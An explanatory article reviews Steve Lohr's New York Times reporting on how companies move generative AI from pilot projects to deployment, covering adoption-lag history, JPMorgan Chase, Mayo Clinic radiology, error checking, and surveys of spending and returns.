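# Steve Lohr's reporting on how companies adopt generative AI

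## Who Steve Lohr is and why he expects adoption to take years

Steve Lohr is a journalist who has covered technology, business and economics for The New York Times. He joined the paper in December 1979, aged 28, as he recalled in WRAL's *Now He Pulls Data Off the Web*, and soon left New York to spend a decade as a foreign correspondent in Tokyo, Manila and London. He began covering technology in the early 1990s, according to Simon & Schuster's *Steve Lohr*, a biography taken from the Times website, and was on the team that won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting for its work on Apple and other technology companies. World Science Festival's *Steve Lohr* lists two of his books: *Go To* (2001), a history of software and programming, and *Data-ism* (2015), about data science and decision-making. Hachette Book Group's *Steve Lohr* adds a third, *U.S. v. Microsoft*, which he co-wrote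 about the antitrust case. His coverage of that case earned him a Pulitzer nomination in 1998, according to Edge's *Steve Lohr*. Most of the biographies that place him on the paper's staff are undated, so it is uncertain whether he still worked there in late 2026.

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of Lohr's work has dealt with how ordinary companies use generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, a 2023 report by the consulting firm, traces the technology to "foundation models", large neural networks that can process huge and varied collections of data and perform more than one task. A bank and a hospital can therefore be interested in the same product. In both places somebody has to check the output, because the models hallucinate, which means they present false statements as fact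 in the same fluent prose as true ones.

Most companies start with a pilot project, a limited trial of a tool before any decision to use it widely. Deployment comes later, if it comes, when the tool enters the everyday work of employees or customers. Lohr's articles return again and again to the distance between the two. The main ones are:

- April 2023, "A.I. Is Coming for Lawyers, Again": what chatbots may do to legal work, a field where earlier predictions of upheaval had proved premature.
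- June 2023, "A.I. May Someday Work Medical Miracles. For Now, It Helps Do Paperwork": doctors who use the software to write up patient visits.
- August 2023, "The A.I. Revolution Is Coming. But Not as Fast as Some People Think": his fullest argument for a slow spread.
- February 2024, "Generative A.I.'s Biggest Impact Will Be in Banking and Tech, Report Says": estimates of which industries the technology will touch most.
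- May 2025, "Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon": a profession that experts had expected AI to replace. Prowly's *Steve Lohr*, an entry in a media database, lists it among his recent work.
- August 2025, "Companies Are Pouring Billions Into A.I. It Has Yet to Pay Off": heavy spending with little effect on profit so far.

The last of these concerns the productivity paradox, an old puzzle in economics in which companies spend heavily on a new technology but measured output per hour of work doesn't rise to match. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who discussed Lohr's article on his blog about innovation, writes that American labor productivity grew by close to 3 percent a year in the decades after the Second World War, then slowed markedly in the 1970s and 1980s, just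 as businesses were buying computers. Faster growth returned in the mid-1990s and lasted about a decade.

Electricity took even longer. It arrived in the early 1880s, but productivity growth did not pick up for 40 years, until companies had worked out how to rearrange their factories around it, with new processes such as the assembly line. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson applied the same explanation to AI in a 2017 working paper that Wladawsky-Berger summarizes. Technology can advance faster than people and institutions change, and the more a technology can transform, the more a company has to rebuild before it sees a gain.

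### The argument of August 2023

Lohr made his own version of this case nine months after ChatGPT appeared, in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted. It starts at JPMorgan Chase, whose technology chief called the new chatbots "transformative" while the bank was blocking ChatGPT from its computers. Lohr found a similar mix of enthusiasm and caution across corporate America, and he thought history explained much of it. From steam power to the internet, a long gap, known as the adoption lag, has separated the arrival of a major technology from the broad adoption that changes industries and helps the economy grow.

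Lohr's main example of slow adoption is the internet. Netscape introduced its browser in 1994, and an IBM executive told Lohr that ChatGPT's release was a "Netscape moment" for generative AI. In the 1990s people confidently predicted that the web would disrupt retailing, advertising and the media. They were right, but the disruption came more than a decade later than they expected, after the dot-com bubble had burst.

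Over that decade, the technology improved and its costs fell. Broadband became common, engineers built payment systems that shoppers found easy to use, and audio and video streaming got much better. An online shop needed other companies to provide its customers with decent connections and a simple way to pay. Investors funded a great deal of trial and error along the way, and Lohr saw the same flood of money beginning again. Generative AI start-ups raised $15.3 billion in the first half of 2023, nearly three times their total for all of 2022.

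A new technology also needs applications that make it useful. Early personal computers looked like toys for hobbyists until the spreadsheet gave businesses a reason to buy them. In 2023, Lohr suggested that small companies building applications on top of language models could play a similar role. One example was Seek AI, founded in 2021 by Sarah Nagy, who had led a data science team at the investment firm Citadel. Its software lets someone such as a retail manager type a question about sales, then turns the question into a coded query and runs it on the company's data. An answer that used to take a data team a couple of weeks could come back within a day. Seek AI had about two dozen customers, most of them still running pilot projects.

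In Lohr's account, the last thing a technology needs in order to spread is people who understand it and take their skills into other industries. Davis Liang, a computer scientist, for example, left an AI group at Meta for Abridge, a start-up whose software records and summarizes patient visits for doctors. An industry starts to work differently only after enough people have made such moves, the bottlenecks are gone and the applications are built.

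Lohr's history is sound, but it is less useful for forecasting than it seems. Every technology he mentions eventually succeeded, so a manager can't use the examples to judge whether generative AI will. The waits also varied, from a little over a decade for internet retailing to four decades for electricity. And the steps overlap. By Lohr's evidence, investment, the formation of start-ups and the movement of skilled people were all under way within a year of ChatGPT's release. That could mean a slow process was just beginning, or that the process was already moving faster than the earlier ones.

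### Eight to 27 years

Lohr cited a forecast from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, that mainstream adoption of generative AI applications was eight to 27 years away. Counted from 2023, that is between 2031 and 2050. Lohr called the forecast "neither short nor precise". The range is wide because the institute ran its model with different assumptions about economic cycles, regulation, corporate cultures and management decisions. Michael Chui, a partner at the institute, told Lohr that "what happens is largely the result of human choices."

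This range is easy to confuse with a better-known one from the same year. McKinsey also estimated that half of the time people now spend on work activities would be automated between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. That forecast counts hours of work and covers other technologies as well as generative AI. Lohr's range is for the spread of generative AI applications, and he does not say what share of companies or workers would have to use them for that use to count as mainstream.

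Lohr's readers would recognize the reasons for delay in McKinsey's model. Engineers need time to turn a laboratory capability into a product that does a particular job. The product then has to cost less than the labor it replaces, so in the model automation arrives later in India or Mexico than in countries with higher wages. Even a product that works and saves money takes years to spread.

The most important assumption behind the timeline Lohr cites is that technology already known in 2023 would improve steadily, with no future breakthroughs. McKinsey's earlier forecasts show how much a breakthrough can change such a timeline. They had half of work time being automated between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. Generative AI led McKinsey to move that midpoint eight years earlier. McKinsey had also named 2027 as the earliest year in which software might match a typical person at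 understanding natural language, and it revised that to 2023 in the new analysis.

Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the best models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. This progress has been faster than the "steady improvement" that the eight-to-27-year range assumes, so any remaining support for the range has to come from companies being slow to adopt AI.

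### Whether the old lag still applies

There are good reasons to doubt the comparison with electricity or the early web. An office worker in 2023 only had to open a browser to use generative AI, while a factory owner in 1900 had to rewire a building and move the machines to use electricity. Online retailing had to wait for broadband and payment systems, but these were already in place when generative AI arrived, so it could spread through them from its first day. Generative AI can also write software, which is part of the work that Lohr assigns to start-ups, so it might become useful sooner than the personal computer, which was a toy for years before it had a spreadsheet program.

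Part of the lag seems to have shrunk. In 2023 Lohr wrote that widespread use at many companies could be years away. By 2025 most companies in McKinsey's research reported using generative AI somewhere, though about as many saw no significant effect on profit. Adoption therefore took about two years, if it means only that a company has the tool and some of its people use it. Lohr's historical examples are about wide and productive use, which has yet to happen. In August 2025 he still thought "it could be years" before a payoff reached the whole economy.

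Organizations slow this second kind of adoption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in the technology will. They still call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But even if AI found promising drugs much faster than chemists do, the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Self-driving cars meet resistance even though they are safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Lohr bases the lag he expects on the same class of inventions.

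Kapoor and colleagues do not treat the obstacles as permanent. They found that trials are the bottleneck, and they ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by running more of it on computers. On this view, institutions partly choose how long adoption takes, which is close to what Chui told Lohr in 2023.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects something much faster. Early in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November Patel expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel reasons that if AI research is automated, a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and GPT-6. Models do best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics. Much of AI research is like that, since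 a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error in predicting unseen text. Improvements found this way tend to be general. For example, researchers devised the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at many other tasks.

METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly because its staff use AI in their research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

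Those figures are a problem for a simple version of Lohr's argument, because they show a company reorganizing its central work around a new tool in about six months. But the company is unusual because its employees build the tool, understand its faults, and can often test its output immediately. A hospital or an insurer has few of these advantages.

One reader objected that people who use AI all day in ordinary jobs see nothing like the change Patel describes. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that current systems are worse than humans at almost everything and that it is "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Patel says it can solve a Millennium Prize problem, but "it can't be my video editor." Patel's prediction is about later systems.

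The two sides disagree less about how offices use AI in 2026 than about what would happen if an AI matched the best expert in every field. Such an AI might not need a start-up to build an application around it. A company could put it to work much as it would a new employee, and it could also help redesign the company's procedures. Several of Lohr's steps would then become one. Kapoor and colleagues doubt the premise because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The clinical trials they cite would also still be slow, because patients take time to respond to a drug, however capable the AI that designed it.

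The organizational half of the argument seems stronger for regulated industries and for work whose quality is hard to check. It seems weaker for software, where Lohr's historical lag may already be a bad guide. An explosion in AI progress that produced systems more competent than any human expert would upset the argument everywhere, and informed people disagree widely about how likely that is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel (2026) published on November 27, Ege Erdil gave it about a 20 percent chance of happening before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, near the middle of the span that Lohr reported in 2023, although full automation is a far more drastic change than the one McKinsey was trying to date.

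## How companies turn trials into working tools

The companies in Lohr's articles take similar steps between a pilot project and deployment. They restrict access to public chatbots and let a small group experiment on a private network. They close the weaker projects, then give some employees an assistant that draws on the company's own data, while a person remains responsible for the result. Finally, they give more employees access. Lohr never presents these steps as a model, and few of the companies take every step in order. JPMorgan Chase, which he wrote about in 2023 and 2025, follows them most closely.

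### JPMorgan Chase from 2023 to 2026

When the bank blocked ChatGPT in 2023, it also told its 300,000 workers not to put any bank information into generative AI tools. In the article that Deccan Herald reprinted, Lori Beer, the bank's global chief information officer, cited the risk of leaking confidential data, questions about how the data would be used, and doubts about the accuracy of the answers. An employee who pastes a client's accounts into a public chatbot sends them to another company's computers. So the bank built a walled-off network where a few hundred data scientists and engineers could try the technology, for example in tech support and software development. It had trademarked the name IndexGPT for a possible investment product, but Beer said the product was "not close to launching yet."

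By July 2024 the bank was giving access to employees who were not specialists. In an internal memo, it offered "many" employees in asset and wealth management a tool called LLM Suite and told them to think of it as a research analyst, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2024). A year later, about 200,000 employees had a general-purpose assistant for retrieving data, answering business questions and writing reports, and roughly half of them used it regularly, according to Oman Observer's *Companies are pouring billions into AI. It has yet to pay off* (2025), a reprint of Lohr's August article. Wealth advisers also had a more specialized assistant. The bank said it helped them find information and make recommendations nearly twice as fast, and that sales rose.

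American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* explains what happened in between. LLM Suite is a layer of software between employees and language models from OpenAI and other suppliers, so the bank can swap one model for another. The bank tests each model for safety and security before using it. Derek Waldron, the chief analytics officer, said the bank does not let outside companies train their models on its data, including employees' prompts, which contain a lot of information. Before his team connects a new collection of data, it asks who is responsible for the data and whether they contradict or duplicate another source. A company can skip most of this work in a pilot project that uses a few hand-picked documents, but not in a tool for 200,000 people. This helps explain why the bank needed about two years to give its staff the kind of tool they could already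 use at home.

The bank's decision to build its own platform also made the tool easier to pay for. Suppliers generally charge for each user, so managers want to know in advance what each license will earn. With LLM Suite, the only variable cost is computing, so an employee who never opens the tool adds no cost.

Beer told Lohr that the bank had shut down probably hundreds of AI projects, but that many of these prototypes had produced concepts and code used in projects it kept. For example, a team building a tool to search contracts might work out how to connect the documents and control who sees them, and another team could reuse both solutions even if nobody wanted the contract tool. Shared systems make such reuse easier. In JPMorganChase's *2025 Annual Report*, chief executive Jamie Dimon argues that small teams can't all build their own systems and need companywide platforms for data,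 AI and coding. Still, Beer was defending her own decisions, and Lohr's article has no figure for what the closed projects cost or how much of their code survived. Some of them surely failed, but a survey of abandoned projects would count them all as failures.

The assistant kept spreading after Lohr's article. By July 2026, 150,000 employees used the bank's internal language model every week, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026) reports that the bank also had about 1,000 uses for AI, and that around 50 of these were its largest efforts, in areas such as fraud detection, risk management and document review. Ducellier (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, similarly says that 5 percent had a "significant" impact. But PYMNTS describes the thousand uses as under development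 and Ducellier describes them as deployed, so the total is poor evidence of how many trials became working tools.

Dimon also said in July 2026 that AI had cut jobs by 30 to 40 percent in some units, with most of the affected employees offered other jobs at the bank. A year earlier, Lohr had written that in most cases the technology was a long way from replacing workers, which is now out of date for at least those units. The size of the units is unclear, and what the bank calls AI includes older machine learning as well as generative AI.

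Dimon rejects the comparison with electricity and the internet that Lohr uses to explain the lag in adoption, and writes that AI will probably spread far faster. JPMorgan's experience partly supports this, since the bank went from a ban to 200,000 users in two years. But it still restricts some uses. In June 2026 it barred its Hong Kong staff from using Claude, Anthropic's model, according to *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026). Goldman Sachs had taken a similar step in April.

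### What the time savings add up to

Lohr's figures for time saved come from the companies themselves and usually cover one user or one task. The average saving across the whole workforce is much smaller.

Johnson Controls, a large supplier of building equipment, fed the operating and service manuals for its machines into an AI program that summarizes a fault, suggests repairs and sends both to the technician's tablet. In testing, the program cut 10 to 15 minutes from repair calls of an hour or more, which is at most 25 percent of a call. But fewer than 2,000 of the company's 25,000 field workers, or under 8 percent, had the program in August 2025. If they make as many calls as their colleagues, the time saved across all calls is below 2 percent, or about a minute per call.

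Full deployment would raise the average saving to whatever the program saves in ordinary use, which could be less than in testing. Even then, a shorter call earns the company money only if technicians can fit in more work or the company needs fewer of them. Vijay Sankaran, the company's technology chief, had larger hopes for AI that improves sales, procurement, manufacturing and finance together, but he expected that to take at least five years.

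JPMorgan's regular users reported spending "up to four hours" less a week on basic office tasks, or up to 10 percent of a 40-hour week. If all 100,000 or so of them saved the full four hours, the average saving would be two hours, or 5 percent, across the 200,000 people with access. Across the whole bank, which has more than 320,000 employees according to JPMorganChase's *Future-Ready by Design*, a 2026 letter from its chief operating officer, it would be about an hour and a quarter, or 3 percent.

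The true figure must be lower, because "up to" describes the best case. In May 2025 Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, put the average at one or two hours a week, according to American Banker. If this is the average for regular users, the saving across the bank is 19 to 38 minutes per employee per week, or roughly 1 to 1.5 percent of working time. That is still useful to a company this large, but it would be hard to see in the bank's profits.

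After several pilot projects, some of which it closed, USAA, which sells insurance and banking services to military families, gave its 16,000 customer service workers an assistant that helps them find correct answers to specific questions. USAA said that workers liked it very much but that it had no figure yet for the financial payoff, if any. Its call centers average 200,000 calls a day, so saving one minute per call would free more than 3,300 hours of work daily. The value of a more accurate answer is harder to estimate, since a customer who gets the wrong one may call back, complain or leave.

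Doctors saved the most time per person in Lohr's reporting. *A.I. Outshines In Health Care. At Paperwork* (June 2023) describes Matthew Hitchcock, a family physician in Tennessee who used to spend up to two hours an evening typing notes on the day's patients. With Abridge's note-taking software, he finished in about 20 minutes. Over five days that saves as much as eight hours, twice JPMorgan's best case. Michelle Thompson, a physician in Pennsylvania, saved nearly two hours a day and used some of the time for a yoga class or a long family dinner. Both are satisfied users, so their results may be better than most. Real gains like theirs can also be missing from productivity statistics. Hitchcock, for example, had done his paperwork after his children went to bed, and he was still looking to hire another doctor.

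### Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "just completely obvious" AI would outperform them within five years. Lohr (2025) reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400.

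Mayo's radiology department decided to invest in AI, partly because of Hinton's warning, and by 2025 it had an AI team of 40 people. The clinic as a whole was using more than 250 AI models, some its own and some licensed, most heavily in radiology and cardiology. Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist, helped design and test one that measures kidney volume, which can help predict failing function before blood tests reveal it. She used to estimate the volume with an on-screen ruler and some guesswork. The tool measures it at a click, saving her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Lohr does not report how many of these images she reads, so her weekly time savings are unclear.

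Potretzke was happy to give up measuring but would not give up "interpretive conclusions." One reason is that most of the tools look for a single thing. In *Premature Autopsy*, an extract from a 2026 book on AI in health care, Wachter describes a demonstration in which software found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed a fracture an inch away in the other, because its makers had not trained it on that bone. A radiologist reading an abdominal scan has to watch for hundreds of diseases. The patient's history matters too. Wachter, a physician, recalls that in the early years of AIDS a radiologist might call the same faint smudge on a chest X-ray normal in one man and a deadly pneumonia in another, depending on the patient's age and sexuality. Radiologists also spend much of their time advising other doctors and talking to patients.

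Regulation reinforces these limits. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews radiology software one diagnosis at a time, so a hospital that wants help with ten diseases may have to buy ten products. Each approval takes many months and may cost over $1 million.

Doctors' reactions to the software can also cancel its benefits. American hospitals widely adopted computer-assisted mammography in the 1990s, but its accuracy fell sharply in everyday practice. Wachter attributes this to doctors' fear of missing a cancer, which led them to order biopsies of anything the computer flagged, even if they would otherwise have judged it harmless.

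A Swedish trial from 2023 had much better results because it used AI to set how many radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to the usual system, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to one in which AI read it first. If the AI found nothing suspicious, one radiologist checked the scan. Otherwise, two did. Radiologists detected 20 percent more cancers in the AI group and did 44 percent less reading. The trial supports Lohr's argument better than the kidney tool does, because the hospitals gained by reorganizing the work as well as by speeding up one task.

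Mayo's experience is imperfect evidence about generative AI because most of these tools are specialized image models, which do not write text and which regulators have approved for a narrow purpose. Lohr made this distinction in 2023, when doctors told him that generative AI was very different from approved software for scanning images. Mayo's approach still applies, since doctors helped build the tools, tested them on their own work and continued to make the decisions. The slow pace may not apply, because much of it came from using tools that each recognize only one disease. A general model that could read the whole scan along with the patient's records would remove that obstacle, but it would still need regulators' approval and doctors' trust.

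Demand for radiologists remained strong in 2026. Wachter describes a nationwide shortage, after a period when forecasts like Hinton's scared students away. In 2020, graduates of American medical schools filled only 41 percent of the country's radiology training places, but by 2024 the number choosing the field had nearly doubled. In *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, Stempniak cites an American College of Radiology forecast that the number of radiologists will grow by 26 percent over 30 years. This forecast covers only supply, so it can't show how many radiologists hospitals will want in the 2050s.

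Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Wachter largely agrees, and suspects that over several decades medicine will come to need fewer radiologists, or the same number to read far more scans.

### Errors, leaks and the cost of checking

A tool that makes mistakes saves time only if checking its work is quicker than doing the work. This largely explains the order in which companies deploy generative AI. Abridge links each part of its summary to the transcript of the visit, so a doctor who was in the room can confirm a doubtful line in seconds. To check a diagnosis properly, however, a doctor has to examine the evidence again. In 2023, the University of Kansas Medical Center had ten physicians trying note-taking software and planned to offer it to all 2,200, but it kept generative AI away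 from diagnosis. "In medicine, we can't tolerate hallucinations," its chief medical informatics officer told Lohr.

Banks have a similar problem with investment advice, because a client may not discover for years that a recommendation was bad. The adviser therefore has to judge it beforehand. In early 2026 Mary Erdoes, who runs JPMorgan's asset and wealth management business, cautioned that algorithms' output still requires professional judgment, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan’s Dimon Positions AI as Competitive Banking Battleground*.

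In a July 2024 article about mathematics, Lohr explained where many of the errors come from. Chatbots predict which words are likely to come next, and a likely answer to a sum may be wrong. In the Star's reprint, *Why artificial intelligence often struggles with math* (2024), OpenAI reported that its newest model scored nearly 64 percent on problems that combined images with mathematical reasoning, up from 58 percent for the previous model. Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, had started sending many numerical problems to a calculator program instead of having its AI tutor solve them.

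Giving a language model a calculator still makes sense, even though AI can no longer be called weak at mathematics in general after the Olympiad and Millennium Prize results. A company that needs an exact figure can have ordinary software compute it and let the language model interpret the question and word the answer. David Ferrucci, who led the team behind IBM's Watson and founded a company that combines the two, told Lohr that "for a lot of things that really matter, painful precision is required."

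Models also still guess when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm counts the share it answered wrongly rather than declined. A model that answers many questions correctly can still have a high rate. In the firm's fall 2026 tests, leading models still guessed, some far more often than others. A company can therefore reduce guessing considerably by testing models for it before choosing one, rather than simply buying the model with the highest overall score.

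Errors and leaks become more serious as a company widens access. More employees type in confidential material, and the assistant draws on more of the company's records. JPMorgan has also introduced an assistant that can act for employees as well as answer their questions, and its chief operating officer writes in JPMorganChase's letter that security has to grow along with such agents. Wider use also multiplies rare mistakes. If an assistant were wrong once in every hundred calls, a pilot covering 500 calls would produce about five errors, few enough for a manager to review by hand. At USAA's volume, with workers consulting it on every call, the same assistant would produce 2,000 errors a day.

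## What companies spend and what they get back

USAA had no figure for the financial return on its call-center assistant, and according to Lohr that was typical. His August 2025 article, which Oman Observer reprinted, takes its numbers from McKinsey, IDC, S&P Global and Gartner, all of which sell research or advice to companies that buy or make AI. The numbers mostly support his conclusion, but the two surveys behind them date from 2024, and several figures are easy to misread.

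### Wide use and little profit

Lohr wrote that nearly eight in ten companies used generative AI and that just as many reported "no significant bottom-line impact." He was citing McKinsey's *Seizing the agentic AI advantage*, a 2025 report that called this mismatch the "gen AI paradox." The underlying survey, published in McKinsey's *The state of AI*, covered 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024. In it, 78 percent said their organization used AI in at least one business function. That share covers AI of every kind, including older software that forecasts or classifies. For generative AI, it was 71 percent. McKinsey mislabeled the 78 percent as generative AI use in the later report, and Lohr repeated the mistake.

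Over 80 percent of survey respondents said generative AI had no tangible effect on their whole organization's earnings before interest and taxes, a standard measure of operating profit. Their companies could still have benefited from it. If a company earns $100 million a year and its AI tools add $1 million, profit rises by 1 percent. A mild winter might change profit by more than that, so an executive could honestly report no tangible effect. In the same survey, more respondents than before reported higher revenue or lower costs in the business units that used generative AI.

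McKinsey's explanation is that general assistants spread small savings across many employees. Tools built for one function could earn more, but about 90 percent of them were stuck in pilot projects. The firm blames scattered initiatives, poor data, isolated AI teams, and middle managers who fear disruption, among other things. It recommends using AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, and redesigning work around them. McKinsey, which sells help with both, illustrates its argument with three projects by its own AI arm, but for two of them it gives only "potential" gains.

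### How much money is involved

Lohr's spending figure comes from IDC, a market research firm, which expected businesses to invest $61.9 billion in generative AI in 2025, up 94 percent from about $32 billion in 2024. A year earlier, IDC had forecast in *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) that generative AI spending would grow 59.2 percent a year to $202 billion in 2028. That rate implies $31 billion for 2024, close to the $32 billion implied by Lohr's figure, and $50 billion for 2025. So IDC seems to have raised its 2025 estimate by about $12 billion in a year.

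Some of this money probably came from the AI industry itself. IDC's 2024 guide counts spending on hardware and services as well as software. For AI as a whole, IDC lists software and information services among the industries that spend the most, and it expected providing infrastructure to be the largest single use.

Gartner (2025) put generative AI spending in the same year at $644 billion, ten times IDC's figure, mostly because it used a broader definition. Its total included $398 billion for devices such as phones and PCs with AI features, and $181 billion for servers. Software and services came to only $65 billion. John-David Lovelock, the Gartner forecaster whom Lohr quotes, said that consumers "are not chasing these features" and would end up buying them because manufacturers were making them standard. Comparing Gartner's total with companies' profits therefore mostly means comparing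 those profits with sales of phones and computers.

### Companies that dropped most of their projects

Lohr reported that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI pilot projects rose from 17 percent to 42 percent by the end of 2024. The figures come from *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (Johnston, 2025), a report for S&P Global's subscribers that the chipmaker AMD also licensed. Its survey covered 1,006 midlevel and senior managers and technology staff in North America and Europe, who answered between October 21 and November 25, 2024, according to S&P Global (2025). Lohr dated the 42 percent figure correctly, but *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) gives it as the result for 2025 "so far."

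S&P's 42 percent is the share of companies that abandoned most of their projects, not the share of projects that failed. A company that drops two of its three projects counts toward that figure, but one that drops 140 of 300 does not. The same survey found that, on average, organizations scrapped 46 percent of their projects between the first trial and broad use.

Among organizations investing in AI, the share using generative AI throughout the organization rose from 13 to 27 percent over the same year. Johnston suspects that deploying it so quickly caused many of the failures. Most respondents still saw some benefit. For example, 76 percent reported a positive effect on their goals for revenue growth, down from 81 percent. But 46 percent of those whose organizations had invested in generative AI could not name a goal on which it had a strong positive effect. S&P's respondents sound happier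 than McKinsey's partly because it is much easier for AI to help toward a goal than to raise a company's profit.

Johnston told Lohr that projects often failed because of "human factors," such as a lack of skills or resistance from employees and customers. In the survey, companies with high failure rates did meet more resistance. Resistance may have caused the failures, but tools that worked badly could also have caused the resistance. Skills were a concern for 27 percent of organizations, but only 8 percent called them their main concern. Cost was the most common consideration in choosing projects.

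Employees resist AI partly because they fear for their jobs, according to Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*. Ma, who teaches business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues analyzed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that attitudes toward AI worsened sharply when companies announced layoffs because of it. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive. Managers' optimism, judged from about 10,000 earnings-call transcripts, was not significantly related to productivity. These are correlations, and a well-run company may have both contented employees and good results for other reasons. Still, they suggest that a company that cuts staff to pay for AI may get less out of it.

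Lohr noted that the suppliers of AI technology and advice were already benefiting. He named Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which sell AI software, and Nvidia, which sells the chips. Their early lead makes sense because a supplier gets paid when a customer signs up, even if the pilot project fails, while the customer profits only after its employees work differently. McKinsey and Gartner sell advice on AI, so they can also gain business when clients are disappointed with the technology.

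### The "95 percent" from MIT

Lohr's article appeared within weeks of a more alarming claim, that 95 percent of generative AI pilot projects fail. The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that MIT NANDA, an MIT research project, published in July 2025. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Lohr did not use the 95 percent figure, but his article is easy to confuse with the report because he quoted Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT.

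"The GenAI Divide" found that 60 percent of organizations had evaluated AI tools made for a specific task, 20 percent had reached a pilot project and 5 percent had put such a tool into production. The other 95 percent includes organizations that never ran a pilot. Of all the organizations that ran one, a quarter put the tool into production. For general chatbots, about 83 percent of trials led to deployment.

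The researchers nevertheless wrote that 95 percent of organizations were "getting zero return," which their method can't establish. They counted a specialized tool as successful if users or executives had described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool with a modest benefit, or one that nobody praised in an interview, would count as a failure. They acknowledged that the figures came from interviews rather than company accounts, that sample sizes varied and that organizations might define success differently. If the 5 percent refers to the 52 organizations interviewed, only two or three succeeded.

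They also found that only 40 percent of companies said they had bought an official subscription to a language model, but employees at more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools for work. Any time these employees saved would not appear in an evaluation of the company's own projects, which makes "zero return" even less plausible. S&P's survey is better evidence that many trials came to nothing, because it had a larger sample and a clearer question.

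### What finance executives reported

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues), published in May 2026, provides better evidence on the payoff. It reports a survey of 734 financial executives, conducted near the end of 2025. Most were chief financial officers, and they worked at companies across 48 states and every major industry except farming and government. The researchers work for Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks, so unlike Lohr's four firms, they don't sell AI advice.

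The executives estimated how much AI had changed their company's revenue, employment and output per worker, choosing from ranges such as 1 to 5 percent. The researchers took the middle of each range and counted "little to no change" as zero. They then compared two measures of productivity. The perceived gain is the executives' direct answer about output per worker. The implied gain comes from a calculation:

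implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised a company's revenue by 1 percent and reduced its staff by half a percent, the implied gain would be 1.5 percent.

For 2025, the average implied gain was 0.6 percent. The perceived gain was about three times as large, at 1.7 percent for small companies and 2.1 percent for those with at least 500 workers. For 2026, the executives' forecasts implied an average gain of 1.8 percent, and more than 2 percent in finance and highly skilled services.

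The smaller number, like the larger one, depends on the executives' judgment of what AI had caused. The researchers think the gap is probably a delay. Employees already do some tasks faster, but they also spend time experimenting and learning, and the extra revenue comes later. The perceived gains for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026 in all four sectors they studied, which supports this explanation. But the 2026 figure was a forecast by the same executives, so the pattern could also appear if they were too optimistic both times. Some of the gap could also be permanent, for instance if AI helps employees write better internal reports that no customer pays for.

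Companies' spending looks modest beside the billions in Lohr's headline. The median small company planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large one $300,000. Gartner's average for generative AI alone in 2024 was about $1.9 million per company, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025), but a few very heavy spenders can pull up an average. Per employee, the median was $357 at small companies and $258 at large ones. For an employee who costs $70,000 a year, $357 equals the cost of about 12 minutes of work per 40-hour week. A company could easily recover that much without any visible change in its profit.

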